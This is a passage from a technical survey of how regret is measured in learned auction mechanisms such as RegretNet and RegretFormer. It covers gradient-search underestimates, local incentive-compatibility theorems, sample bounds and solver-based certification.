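- k bids drawn at random from the whole range.

For RegretNet and ALGnet, You and colleagues set k to 0, which gives 11 starts in an auction with ten items. For RegretFormer they needed k = 80, which gives 251 starts, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 on bids that range from 0 to 1. They set out to make regret estimates less sensitive to such settings, but their procedure has its own settings that depend on the network being tested.

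They validated it on ALGnet. With two items, they compared it with an exhaustive search over a grid of a thousand bids per item, or a million combinations for each bidder and profile. An exhaustive search was impossible with ten items, so they compared it with the gradient search using 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps.

| Setting | ALGnet's own test | Single-item lower bound | Item-wise sum | Guided search | Benchmark |
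|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.28 (exhaustive) |
| 2 × 2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.72 (exhaustive) |
| 5 × 2 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 (exhaustive) |
| 3 × 10 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 6.28 | 4.73 | 4.72 (gradient search) |
| 5 × 10 | 2.48 | 2.49 | 5.50 | 5.25 | 5.24 (gradient search) |

The guided search and ALGnet's own test both come within 0.01 of the exhaustive result in all three small settings. Two items are evidently too few to tell a good search from a poor one, at least on this network. The two methods' results differ with ten items, where the true regret is unknown.

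The large-setting benchmark that You and colleagues label "near optimal" is another lower bound. The guided search slightly exceeded it in the 5 × 10 setting, so the benchmark was below the maximum there. The guided search also fell short of the maximum in the 3 × 10 setting, where it reached 4.73 and the sensitivity experiment reached 4.78. Two gradient searches that agree to within about one percent may both be close to the maximum, or both may miss the same distant misreport.

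In the largest setting, the 5 × 10 auction, the guided search took 1.19 hours and the benchmark took 216.9, so the guided search was about 180 times faster. For the 3 × 10 auction, the paper reports the benchmark's running time as 47.6 hours in one place and 4.26 in another, so the guided search, at 0.27 hours, was either 176 or 16 times faster.

### Regret in the re-evaluated models

You and colleagues then ran the guided search on the other models. The last column is computed from their figures.

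| Setting | Model | Revenue | Regret, own test | Regret, guided search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | RegretNet | 0.878 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 2 × 2 | ALGnet | 0.880 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| 2 × 2 | RegretFormer, budget 0.001 | 0.902 | 0.59 | 21.65 | 37 |
| 2 × 2 | RegretFormer, budget 0.0001 | 0.862 | 0.04 | 18.31 | about 460 |
| 2 × 5 | RegretFormer, budget 0.001 | 2.46 | 1.54 | 42.55 | 28 |
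| 3 × 10 | RegretNet | 5.54 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.0 |
| 3 × 10 | ALGnet | 5.55 | 1.56 | 4.73 | 3.0 |
| 3 × 10 | RegretFormer, budget 0.001 | 6.18 | 5.17 | 365.80 | 71 |
| 5 × 10 | RegretNet | 6.76 | 4.72 | 5.25 | 1.1 |
| 5 × 10 | ALGnet | 6.74 | 2.48 | 5.19 | 2.1 |

The January paper reports an increase of over 40 times for RegretFormer in the 3 × 10 setting, but the increase calculated from the paper's figures is 71 times. You and colleagues write "over 70 times" in the conference summary of May 2026.

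RegretNet's measured regret barely changes under the stronger searches, probably because its standard test was already the most thorough. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since the guided search used only deterministic starts on RegretNet and would miss some of the misreports that any gradient search misses. Only an upper bound from a solver could rule out a larger regret.

RegretFormer's new regret of 365.80 thousandths, or about 0.37, is large relative to the bidders' profits. When three bidders have uniform values, the highest value for an item averages 0.75, so ten items are worth at most 7.5. After revenue of 6.18, the bidders keep at most 1.32 in total, or 0.44 each. If 0.37 is an average per bidder, as is usual in this research, finding the best misreports would raise a bidder's profit by more than 80%. If it is the total for all three, the gain is still more than a quarter.

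The new figure also reverses the ranking of the models. Rahme and colleagues proposed the score (√revenue − √regret)². In the 3 × 10 setting, RegretFormer scores 5.83 and RegretNet 5.35 when the regret comes from each model's own test. With the regret from the guided search, RegretFormer drops to 3.54 and RegretNet stays at 5.35. These scores treat the figures as totals, the reading most favourable to RegretFormer. Selling each item in a separate Myerson auction is truthful and earns 5.312. Ranking by this score is only informal when there are several bidders.

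RegretFormer's revenue in the 2 × 2 setting independently proves that its regret is positive. The revenue is 0.902, and Jiang, Parkes and Wang later computed an upper bound of 0.892 on the revenue of any truthful auction. The excess does not show how large the regret is.

The fresh runs don't reproduce the published numbers, which is one limit on what the experiment can show about the published models. Rahme and colleagues reported a regret of 1.93 for ALGnet in the 3 × 10 setting and 3.85 in the 5 × 10 setting, averaged over five training runs. Against those figures, the guided search found about 2.5 and 1.3 times as much regret, rather than 3.0 and 2.1 times. For RegretFormer the discrepancy goes the other way. Ivanov and colleagues reported 1.79 per bidder in the 3 × 10 setting, well under the fresh run's 5.17.

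You and colleagues also give no spread across training runs. The RegretFormer they tested earned 6.18, against a published average of 6.121 with a typical standard deviation of 0.019, so it may not be representative. Another run could have much less regret, or more. But one unlucky run probably doesn't explain all of the regret, because RegretFormer's regret was at least 28 times its original figure in every setting with more than one bidder. In the 1 × 2 setting, which has one bidder, it rose only from 1.21 to 1.71.

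These figures could be too high only if the code has an error, because the guided search reports the gain from actual misreports and never uses the item-wise sum as its answer. An exhaustive check of RegretFormer in the 2 × 2 setting would settle that doubt with little compute. You et al. report such a check only for ALGnet, where it took 25.5 hours.

CITransNet's test underestimated regret too. In the setting tested, each bidder and each item has a public label from 1 to 10, and a bidder's value for an item follows a narrow normal distribution whose centre depends on the two labels. With two bidders and five items, CITransNet's own test gave a regret of 0.11 and the guided search gave 0.69, about six times as much. With three bidders and ten items, the figures were 0.24 and 4.82, about 20 times as much. You et al. attribute the underestimates to too few starts and too few steps in CITransNet's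 test.

None of the four models' designers appears to have published a reply. Outsiders can repeat the test on RegretFormer because Ivanov and colleagues released their code and trained networks, with three networks for each architecture in each of five settings.

Other researchers have become more careful in interpreting searched regret. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, warns that the search can underestimate regret because the problem has many local peaks. Dube's *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), which studies people who bid through automated proxies, treats this underestimation as known and calibrates its estimates against it. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026), by Kong, Liu and colleagues, examines the internal workings of a trained CITransNet. It uses searched regret as one of its measures and states explicitly that this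 figure never exceeds the true regret.

*Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) likewise labels its regret figures as lower bounds and warns against treating them as proof of truthfulness. One auction in its audit has a mean regret of zero to seven decimal places and the largest revenue gain in its group. Either a truthful auction or a search that never left a flat region would produce that zero.

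### Searching only near the truthful bid

All of these searches look for misreports anywhere in the allowed range. A theorem in economics suggests that looking near the true values might be enough. Carroll (2012), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, proved that in many settings an auction that is safe against small misreports is safe against all of them. For additive bidders the theorem needs two conditions:

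1. The set of possible values is convex, so that any point on the straight line between two possible lists of values is also possible. Values between 0 and 1 for each item satisfy this.
2. Every list of values v has a neighbourhood in which small lies don't pay in either direction. A bidder with values v can't gain by reporting a nearby list w, and a bidder with values w can't gain by reporting v.

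The auction is then incentive compatible in full. The proof walks from the truth to the lie in small steps. Let v be the bidder's true values and b any misreport, and mark points on the line between them, wₖ = (1 − αₖ)v + αₖb, with α rising from 0 to 1. Carroll shows that finitely many points are enough for the second condition to hold between each point and the next. Write aₖ and pₖ for the allocation and payment that follow a report of wₖ. The condition gives two inequalities:

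wₖ · aₖ − pₖ ≥ wₖ · aₖ₊₁ − pₖ₊₁

wₖ₊₁ · aₖ₊₁ − pₖ₊₁ ≥ wₖ₊₁ · aₖ − pₖ

Multiply the first by αₖ₊₁ and the second by αₖ, then add them. Because αₖ₊₁wₖ − αₖwₖ₊₁ equals (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)v, the intermediate values drop out and leave

v · aₖ − pₖ ≥ v · aₖ₊₁ − pₖ₊₁

So a bidder with true values v likes each outcome along the line at least as much as the next, and therefore likes the outcome of reporting truthfully at least as much as the outcome of reporting b.

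Both conditions matter. For convexity, suppose every possible value for an item is either below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the auction gives the item away to anyone who bids in the low range but charges 0.80 in the high range. A small lie stays within the same range and changes nothing, but a bidder with value 0.95 gains 0.80 by bidding 0.05. *Convex Choice* (2024) extends the idea to more general preferences and finds that a convexity condition is, in a certain sense, necessary for ruling out all profitable misreports by ruling out small ones.

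Carroll also shows why small lies must fail in both directions. A person must not gain by claiming a nearby preference, and people with nearby preferences must not gain by claiming hers. Imagine a rule that always gives a person the worse of two options, and gives her the second option when she is indifferent. Nobody gains from a small enough lie, because such a lie doesn't change the result for anyone with a strict preference, and an indifferent person doesn't care which option she gets. But the rule is not truthful, and it violates the reverse condition, since people who only just prefer the second option would gain by claiming to be indifferent.

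Okada (2025), in *Accelerating Automated Auction Design using Sufficiency of Local Incentive Compatibility*, used the theorem to train RegretNet faster. For each profile, Okada's version takes one gradient step from the truthful bid, instead of the usual 25 steps, and penalises any resulting gain. Training for the 3 × 10 setting took 1.27 hours instead of 6.51.

The theorem concerns auctions in which a bidder gains exactly nothing from small lies, but a trained network only makes those gains small. If each of the two inequalities can fail by up to ε, the same proof still works, but the errors accumulate. With K equal steps between the truth and the lie, the total gain can be as large as K²ε. For example, if bids run from 0 to 1 and a tester checks misreports up to 0.01 away from the truth, a lie across the whole range takes 100 steps. The local gain then has to be below 0.0000001 to guarantee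 that the full gain is below 0.001.

This loss of precision can occur. Suppose a single bidder has a value v between 0.5 and 1 for one item. If she bids t, she wins with probability 1.5 − t and pays 0.5 − t²/2 whether or not she wins. Her utility is v(1.5 − t) − 0.5 + t²/2, so bidding t instead of v gains her (t − v)²/2. Overbidding by 0.01 gains 0.00005, which most tests would treat as zero. But a bidder with value 0.5 who bids 1 gains 0.125, which doubles her profit and exactly equals K²ε in the formula, with K = 50 steps and ε = 0.00005.

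Okada's one-step search would find no regret in this auction, even though the truthful bid is the worst one the bidder can make. The slope of her utility is t − v, which is zero at the truthful bid, so a gradient step from there leaves the bid unchanged. Carroll points out that local incentive compatibility can be checked with first-order and second-order conditions. These involve both the slope and the curvature of the utility, and a single gradient step uses only the slope.

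Economists have a more encouraging result for problems where people rank options and no money changes hands, such as assigning pupils to schools. *Local Sufficiency for Partial Strategyproofness* (2020) measures truthfulness on a scale where 1 is full truthfulness, and proves that a degree of r against small misreports guarantees at least r² against all misreports. For example, a degree of 0.9 against small misreports guarantees at least 0.81 against all of them. The scale doesn't measure gains in money, so the result doesn't carry over to regret.

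Okada trained auctions with the one-step search, then tested them with a full search from 1,000 random starts. In the 2 × 5 setting, regret was nearly the same as under standard training, at 1.6 thousandths against 1.5. In the 2 × 2 setting it was 0.7 against 0.4. One-step training left the most regret in the largest setting, 3 × 10, where regret was 6.1 against 2.2 and revenue was slightly higher, at 5.675 against 5.635.

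## What a finite test set can prove

Every regret figure so far comes from testing a finite set of valuation profiles, usually 10,000 random ones, and a finite set of misreports at each profile, taken from a grid or the path of a gradient search. Sampling profiles at random can make the average regret too high or too low, and standard statistical methods can bound the likely size of that error. Leaving out misreports can only make regret too low, and adding profiles doesn't fix this. To bound this second error, a tester has to know how the bidder's utility behaves between the tested misreports.

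### Average, percentile and maximum

Most papers summarise the test by mean regret alone. Dütting and colleagues average over bidders as well as profiles, so if only one of five bidders can gain by misreporting, the published figure is a fifth of her average regret. Three invented auctions show how much the mean does not determine.

| Regret across valuation profiles | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
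|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 at every profile | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 at 2% of profiles, 0 at the rest | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 at 0.2% of profiles, 0 at the rest | 0.001 | 0 | 0.5 |

Few bidders would bother to misreport in the first auction. In the third, one profile in 500 offers a gain of 0.5. If these are the profiles in which the bidder's own value for some item is above 0.998, a bidder with such a value gains 0.5 every time by misreporting, without knowing anything about her rivals.

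The 99th percentile exposes the second auction but not the third, whose bad region holds less than 1% of profiles. The maximum exposes both, since a test on 10,000 profiles would include about 20 from the third auction's bad region. It requires no further regret calculations because the tester has already computed the regret at every profile. Regret can also be skewed in real networks, as it was when Curry and colleagues computed certified regrets with a solver.

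### RegretNet's generalisation bound

Dütting and colleagues proved a theorem about how far the regret on a sample of profiles can differ from the expected ex-post regret. It scales values so that no bundle is worth more than 1 to anyone, which means that regret cannot exceed 1 either. Let the *sample regret* be the average, over N random profiles, of the bidder's exact maximum gain at each. With probability at least 1 − δ, every auction in a given class satisfies

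expected regret ≤ sample regret + 2Δ + C′ · √(log(1/δ) / N)

where both regrets are averages over the bidders and C′ is an unspecified constant. The term Δ measures how varied the class is. A class such as "all RegretNets of a certain size" contains infinitely many auctions, but two networks with nearly the same allocations and payments at every profile also have nearly the same regret. It is therefore enough to count how many networks one needs so that every other network is close to one of them. For RegretNet with additive bidders this gives

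Δ ≤ O(√(H · d · log(N · W · max{K, mn}) / N))

where H is the number of hidden layers, K the number of nodes in each, d the total number of weights and W a cap on the sum of their absolute values. The bound shrinks to zero as N grows.

The theorem has to cover the whole class because training uses the sample to choose the network. Covering the whole class makes the bound weak at the scale of the experiments. The network for the 2 × 2 setting has two hidden layers of 100 nodes, or about 22,000 weights, and Dütting and colleagues trained it on 640,000 profiles. Even with W set to 1, the expression under the O is about 1.1. Regret can't exceed 1, so a bound of that size would rule nothing out, though 1.1 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the constants are unknown.

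Fresh profiles give a much better bound because the tester draws them after training, so the bound has to cover only one network. By Hoeffding's inequality, the bound is the sample regret plus √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)). For N = 10,000 profiles and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the added term is 0.012. That is still more than ten times the regret Dütting and colleagues reported for the 2 × 2 setting, which was below 0.001.

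Both bounds assume that the inner maximum is computed exactly. The sample regret in the theorem is the largest gain over every possible misreport, but a search gives only a lower bound on that gain. The theorem bounds expected regret by the sample regret plus an allowance, so it gives no bound in terms of the regret found by a search. Dütting and colleagues acknowledge that training may not solve its optimisation problem exactly, but their theorem has no term for the gain that a search misses.

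The argument would hold if one could prove that the search came within η of the maximum at every profile, because one could then add η to the right-hand side. For RegretFormer in the 3 × 10 setting, the model's own test fell short of the guided search by 0.36 on average, so η was at least that large. Running the model's test on a billion profiles would have reduced the sampling error but not this shortfall.

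### Ten thousand clean profiles

A tester who looks at individual profiles can make a sharper statement than the mean allows. Suppose she checks 10,000 independent profiles and finds no violation, meaning no regret above some tolerance such as 0.001. If a share q of all profiles has a violation, the chance of a clean test is (1 − q)^10,000. This chance equals 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

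A test that finds no violations therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, any violation rate above about 0.03%. An advertising exchange that runs a million auctions could still have violations in up to about 300 of them. If the test finds one violation, the limit rises to about 0.05%.

The tester doesn't need to choose the tolerance in advance. Whatever the largest regret in the test is, she can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of profiles have a higher one. This also bounds the expected regret. If the largest regret among the 10,000 profiles is 0.002 and no regret can exceed 1, the bound is about 0.0023, which is much tighter than Hoeffding's allowance of 0.012.

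The limit is inversely proportional to the number of profiles, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean profiles. In the 5 × 10 setting, testing that many would take more than seven years of computing with the most thorough search You and colleagues ran, and about 15 days with their guided search.

The designer must choose the network before drawing the test profiles, a condition that is easy to violate. If she trains twenty networks and publishes the one with the lowest regret on a test set, she needs a second test set for the calculation, because that network may have scored lowest by chance.

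The other condition is that the check at each profile must catch every violation. If the search catches a violation only one time in ten, a clean test shows that q/10 is at most 0.03%, so q could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 auctions in a million. A clean test puts no limit on how common a kind of violation is if the search never finds that kind. The tester usually doesn't know the detection rate.

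### Profiles that honest bidders rarely produce

The 0.03% applies to profiles drawn from the distribution of true values. Dütting and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not need to predict strategic bids, because they sample true profiles and look for auctions in which bidders report them. This reasoning holds only if the auction is exactly truthful, because rivals who shade their bids change how often each bid profile occurs.

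With many items, modest changes in bidding lead to bid profiles that the test rarely includes. Suppose that in the 3 × 10 setting, with values uniform between 0 and 1, a bidder's two rivals each bid half their value on every item. All twenty of their bids are then below 0.5. Honest rivals produce such a profile with probability 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, so a test on 10,000 honest profiles has about a 1% chance of containing any. The auction could have large regret at every profile of this kind and still pass the test.

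Milder shading weakens the bound less. If the two rivals bid 90% of their values, all their bids fall below 0.9, as they do in 12% of honest profiles. About 1,200 of the 10,000 tested profiles are then relevant, and if none of them shows a violation, the violation rate during play is at most about 0.25%, eight times the original limit. With one item and one rival, half of the test profiles would remain relevant even if the rival halved its bids.

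A tester can allow for this by also drawing profiles with shaded bids, but she has to guess how rivals will shade, which is harder when they are AI agents that adapt their search for misreports.

### Averaging first and searching once

Balcan and colleagues study only kinds of approximate truthfulness that samples can measure. They do not estimate γ for dominant-strategy or ex-post incentive compatibility, because these bounds are worst cases over all profiles and do not depend on the distribution. A one-in-a-billion profile counts as much as any other towards a worst case, but a sample will almost certainly not contain it. Expected ex-post regret avoids this problem because it weights each profile by its probability.

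Their main target is the ex-interim gain, which averages over the rivals' values. The estimate has three steps.

1. Draw N random lists of the other bidders' values.
2. For a pair consisting of a true value v and a bid b, compute what the bidder gains by bidding b instead of v against each of the N lists, and average the gains.
3. Find the pair with the largest average.

As a formula, the estimate for bidder i is

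γ̂ = max over v and b of (1/N) Σₖ [uᵢ(v; (b, v₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾)) − uᵢ(v; (v, v₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾))]

where v₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th list. The averaging comes before the maximum, so the tester searches once, over pairs, whereas expected ex-post regret requires a separate search at every profile.

The seller needs samples of bidders' values but no formula for their distribution. Balcan and colleagues suggest that an advertising exchange could use the estimate to measure how much a move to first-price auctions would weaken the incentive to bid truthfully. The ex-interim version requires bidders' values to be independent, while the weaker ex-ante version allows them to be correlated.

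Because the same N lists are used to judge infinitely many pairs, the sample may understate the gain for some pair. A low *pseudo-dimension* limits this risk. Each pair (v, b) defines a function from the rivals' values to the bidder's utility. The auction's pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set of rival lists that these functions can *shatter*. A set is shattered if each list can be given a target such that, for every subset of the lists, some function is at or below the targets on that subset and above them on the rest. A family with a low pseudo-dimension can't match many arbitrary patterns, so few samples can badly misrepresent it.

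For a first-price auction of one item, the pseudo-dimension is 2. To see why it can't be 3, take three lists whose highest rival bids are r₁ < r₂ < r₃, with targets z₁, z₂ and z₃, and suppose that z₃ is positive. A bidder's utility can exceed z₃ on the third list only if she bids above r₃. She then wins against all three lists and earns the same amount, v − b, each time. A pseudo-dimension of 3 would require that her utility can exceed z₁ and z₃ but not z₂, which is possible only if z₁ < z₂, and also that it can exceed z₂ and z₃ but not z₁, which is possible only if z₂ < z₁. A similar argument covers the case where z₃ is zero or negative.

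With a pseudo-dimension of d, n bidders and utilities between −1 and 1, the true gain exceeds γ̂ by at most

2√((2d/N) · ln(eN/d)) + 2√(ln(2n/δ) / (2N))

with probability 1 − δ. For two bidders, d = 2 and 95% confidence, this allowance is 0.15 with 10,000 samples and 0.018 with a million. The true ex-interim cap in this auction is 0.25 when values are uniform, so 10,000 samples guarantee only that it is below about 0.40. The actual error will usually be much smaller than the allowance, which has to hold for every distribution.

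### Jumps between grid points

Computing the estimate still requires a maximum over infinitely many pairs. Balcan and colleagues give two ways to replace these pairs with a finite set, which they call a *cover*.

The first is a greedy procedure. It keeps adding pairs whose gains across the samples differ noticeably from those of every pair already in the cover, and stops when none remain. This works for any auction, but each round requires checking whether an uncovered pair exists, which can be hard to compute. The upper bound on the cover's size is also very loose. For the first-price auction with 10,000 samples and an accuracy of 0.01, it is about 10²⁸ pairs.

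The second is a uniform grid, which is easy to build but can miss a gain where utility jumps. Balcan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a first-price auction in which a bidder with a value of 1 faces one rival. Truthful bidding earns her nothing, so her gain from a lower bid is whatever that bid earns. The tester has four samples of the rival's bid and tries the bids 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.

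| Samples of the rival's bid | Best gain on the grid | Best gain overall |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.25, by bidding 0.50 | 0.30, by bidding just above 0.40 or 0.60 |
| Bunched: four bids from 0.775 to 0.85 | 0 | 0.15, by bidding just above 0.85 |

With the spread-out samples, a bid of 0.50 beats two of the four rival bids and earns 0.50 each time, for an average of 0.25. A bid just above 0.40 beats the same two and earns almost 0.60 each time, for an average of almost 0.30, so the grid misses a sixth of the gain. With the bunched samples, a bid of 0.75 always loses, and a bid of 1 always wins but earns nothing. All four jumps in utility lie between these two grid points, so the tester finds no profitable misreport.

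*Dispersion* separates the two cases. For each sample, the bidder's utility is a function of her bid, with a jump where she starts to win. A set of N such functions is (w, k)-dispersed if every interval of length 2w contains the jumps of at most k of them. Suppose a bid moves by at most w to the nearest grid point. A function with no jump within w of the original bid changes by at most s · w, where s is the steepest slope of any of the functions. A function with a jump there changes by at most 2, because utilities lie between −1 and 1. The average therefore changes by at most s · w + 2k/N.

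The tester has to move both the true value and the bid to the grid, and each appears in the utility from misreporting and in the utility from honesty. That makes four moves, so the total error from using the grid is at most

4sw + 8k/N

Balcan and colleagues show that, in the auctions they study, one dispersion check covers every true value the bidder might have. The auction doesn't use the true value, so the jumps come at the same bids for all of them. The tester can also count the jumps in her own samples instead of deriving k from theory. For example, if the grid spacing is 0.001 and no window contains more than 50 jumps in 10,000 samples, the grid's error in a first-price auction, where s is 1, is at most 0.004 + 0.04 = 0.044.

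For the theoretical guarantee, Balcan and colleagues assume that the density of each bidder's value never exceeds some number κ, so that values can't bunch too tightly. A grid with a spacing of about 1/(κ√N) is then fine enough, and the total error of the estimate for a first-price auction of one item is

Õ((n + 1/κ) / √N)

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. Tighter bunching means a larger κ and requires a finer grid, as the example suggests. The error halves when the number of samples quadruples.

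Other auctions need far more samples. The table below applies their error rates to three bidders with κ = 1. The last column gives the number of samples needed for an error of about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Auction | Error rate | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, one item | (1/κ + n) / √N | 1,600 |
| Generalised second-price, used for search advertising slots | (1/κ + n^1.5) / √N | 3,800 |
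| Uniform-price, 10 identical units | (1/κ + n · 10²) / √N | 9 million |
| First-price with bids on bundles of 10 items | (1/κ + (n + 1)²⁰ · √10) / √N | about 10²⁷ |

Balcan and colleagues apply their guarantees to auctions with known formulas, not to neural networks, but part of the reasoning carries over. RegretNet's outputs are continuous, so there are no jumps and k is 0. The error then depends on the slope s, which can be very large. In the earlier example, the probability of winning climbs from 0 to 1 as the bid rises by 0.01, so s is around 100 or less, depending on what is at stake. A grid spacing of 0.001 then leaves an allowance of up to 0.4. Halving the spacing halves the allowance but, with ten items, multiplies the number of bids by about a thousand.

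Dütting and colleagues' linear program for the 2 × 3 setting shows how far an auction can violate its constraints between grid points. To use the auction with continuous values, they rounded each bid to the nearest grid value. Its regret was then 0.019, against less than 0.001 for RegretNet, and it violated individual rationality by 0.027 on average. Those violations raised its revenue to 1.53, compared with 1.291 for RegretNet. A finer grid would have helped, but they could not solve the program for one even with more than a week of computing.

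### Two tests from 2026

Recent tests of new auction designs still rely on small sets of profiles and misreports. *Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an auction in which several advertisers share one banner. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, produces k candidate images influenced by the bids. The auction picks the image with the highest total value, calculated from the bids. An advertiser's value is a private number multiplied by a score between 0 and 1 for how well the image matches her caption.

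The first of their two payment rules comes from Myerson's work. If x(b) is the expected score of an advertiser who bids b, she pays

p(b) = b · x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(z) dz

and truthful bidding is a dominant strategy as long as x never falls when b rises. Nobody has a formula for x, so Sun and colleagues estimated it. They held the rival's bid at 0.3, tried 21 bids from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and averaged five runs of the auction at each bid, with k = 5. Using the estimated curve, they computed payments and looked for the best bid on the grid for true values of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Regret stayed below 4% of the truthful utility for both pairs of advertisers in the test.

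Nine values, one rival bid and two pairs of advertisers make 18 profiles. Even if these were drawn at random, finding no violations in them would be consistent with a violation rate of up to 15%.

The grid also weakens the test in a less obvious way, because the payments and the search use the same 21 estimates. Sun and colleagues approximate the integral by joining neighbouring estimates with straight lines. Under that rule, an advertiser with value v who bids one step higher, at v + h, changes her estimated utility by

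−h · (x̂(v + h) − x̂(v)) / 2

where x̂ is the estimated curve. This is a loss whenever the curve rises, and the same holds for longer steps and for bids below v. The test can therefore find regret only where the estimated curve dips. It checks whether 21 noisy estimates are in rising order, which is useful to know, but it leaves out every bid between them.

Sun and colleagues' second payment rule charges each advertiser the loss that her presence causes to the others. It needs far fewer images to compute. It would be truthful if the auction always found the best possible image, but the auction only picks the best of k samples. In the same 18 profiles, regret was mostly below 10% of truthful utility, which they describe as about ten times worse than under the first rule.

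They also estimated ex-post regret for the second rule, using five pairs of advertisers and a grid of both advertisers' values. With k = 50, average regret over the grid was below 15% for every pair and as low as 7% for one, though regret at particular values could be much larger. But this kind of test can also overestimate regret, which a search on a deterministic network cannot do. Each run generates new random images, so a bid may look best partly because it happened to get a favorable image, which the advertiser couldn't have known in advance.

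The other test concerns a market in which AI agents buy computing services from each other, described in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026). Agents report how much their tasks are worth, the market accepts tasks in order of value until the machines are full, and each agent pays the loss it causes to the others. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy if this greedy allocation always achieves the highest possible total value. The allocation does so when the sets of services that depend on each machine are either nested or separate. If two sets partly overlap, it sometimes falls short of the highest total value, and truthful reporting is no longer guaranteed to be a dominant strategy.

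Lovén and colleagues simulated tree and fan layouts, which satisfy the condition, and a crossing layout, which does not. In the first test, one agent at a time multiplied all its values by the same factor while the others stayed truthful. The factors ranged from 0.5 to 1.3, covering both underbidding and overbidding. The middle columns show the agent's average loss compared with truthful reporting. The last column shows the largest gain that any agent made in any round of a second test, which searched a larger set of misreports.

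| Layout | Average loss at factor 0.5 | At 0.9 | At 1.1 | At 1.3 | Largest gain in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.0858 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | 0.0102 | 0 |
| Fan | 0.0867 | 0.0029 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Crossing | 0.0473 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 | 0.0073 | 0.364 |

In the first test, all three layouts looked safe because every misreport lost money on average. The second test let an agent scale its values, swap its highest and lowest, change tasks one by one or withhold some of them. An agent with one to four tasks had between 7 and 24 reports to choose from. Lovén and colleagues ran this search for 20 combinations of agent numbers and machine capacity. On the tree and the fan, the largest gain was zero up to rounding error in all 20. On the crossing layout, agents gained in 13 combinations, the same 13 in which the greedy allocation sometimes missed the optimum.

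The first test missed these gains more because it averaged over misreports than because its set of misreports was smaller. On the crossing layout, a misreport was profitable in 115 runs of the second test, and in 84 of them the best one scaled all values by the same factor. The first test also included such misreports, but it averaged their occasional gains with many losses. At the exact settings of the first test on this layout, the second test found a profitable misreport in eight of ten runs, with a largest gain of 0.244.

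A theorem predicts zero regret for the tree and the fan, and that is stronger evidence than a search over two dozen misreports could provide. Finding zero regret in the search mainly confirms that the simulation implements the rules correctly.

Lovén and colleagues applied the same search to a different market, which adjusts prices over 15 rounds to balance supply and demand and has no such theorem. Agents found profitable misreports in 171 of 600 runs, including some on the tree. They found one in 89 of 150 runs with machines at a tenth of their capacity, but in only 2 of 150 at full capacity. The best misreport was to overstate every value by 10% or 30% in 137 of the 171 cases, and to understate every value in only 4. Testing only underbidding, or testing only at full capacity, would have missed nearly all of these gains.

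## Proving an upper bound with a solver

A search can miss a profitable misreport, so to rule one out, a tester needs a method that accounts for every possible bid. For networks built from simple units, the tester can write the whole network as a list of constraints and give the list to an optimisation solver. Curry and colleagues were the first to do this for learned auctions, in 2020. For one valuation profile, their solver returns the highest utility a bidder could get from any bid. Subtracting the utility of bidding truthfully gives the certified regret.

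### A network as a list of constraints

The method needs networks made of *ReLU* units. Each unit computes x̂, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs x = max(0, x̂). The unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs x̂. If the tester knew which units were on, the network would be a linear function of the bid, and finding the best bid would be a routine linear program.

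Two units are enough to show how this helps. Suppose a bidder values an item at 0.80 and pays her bid b whether or not she wins. Her probability of winning climbs from 0 to 1 as her bid rises from 0.495 to 0.505:

probability = max(0, 100b − 49.5) − max(0, 100b − 50.5)

Bidding truthfully wins the item at a price of 0.80, for a utility of 0. A gradient search that starts at 0.95 and moves in steps of 0.1 jumps over the narrow interval and ends at a bid of 0. That bid also gives a utility of 0, so the search finds no regret.

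The solver instead checks each combination of the units' on and off states. If both are off, the bid is at most 0.495 and utility is −b, which is at most 0. If only the first is on, the bid lies between 0.495 and 0.505 and utility is 79b − 39.6, which reaches 0.295 at the upper end. If both are on, utility is 0.80 − b, again at most 0.295. The second unit cannot be on while the first is off. These cases cover every bid, so the regret is exactly 0.295.

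To describe both states of a unit at once, the program gives it a variable δ that must equal 0 or 1. Suppose the unit's input always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Four constraints then force the correct output:

x ≥ 0, x ≥ x̂, x ≤ u · δ, x ≤ x̂ − l · (1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints leave only x = x̂. With δ = 0, the first and third leave only x = 0. The wrong choice of δ has no solution. If x̂ = 2, for example, δ = 0 would require x to be at most 0 and at least 2. A program that combines whole-number variables like δ with continuous ones is a *mixed-integer program*.

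In the program for one bidder, the variables are her bid and the state and output of every unit. Her true values and the rivals' bids are constants, and the solver maximises

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vᵢⱼ − pᵢ

over all the bids she could submit.

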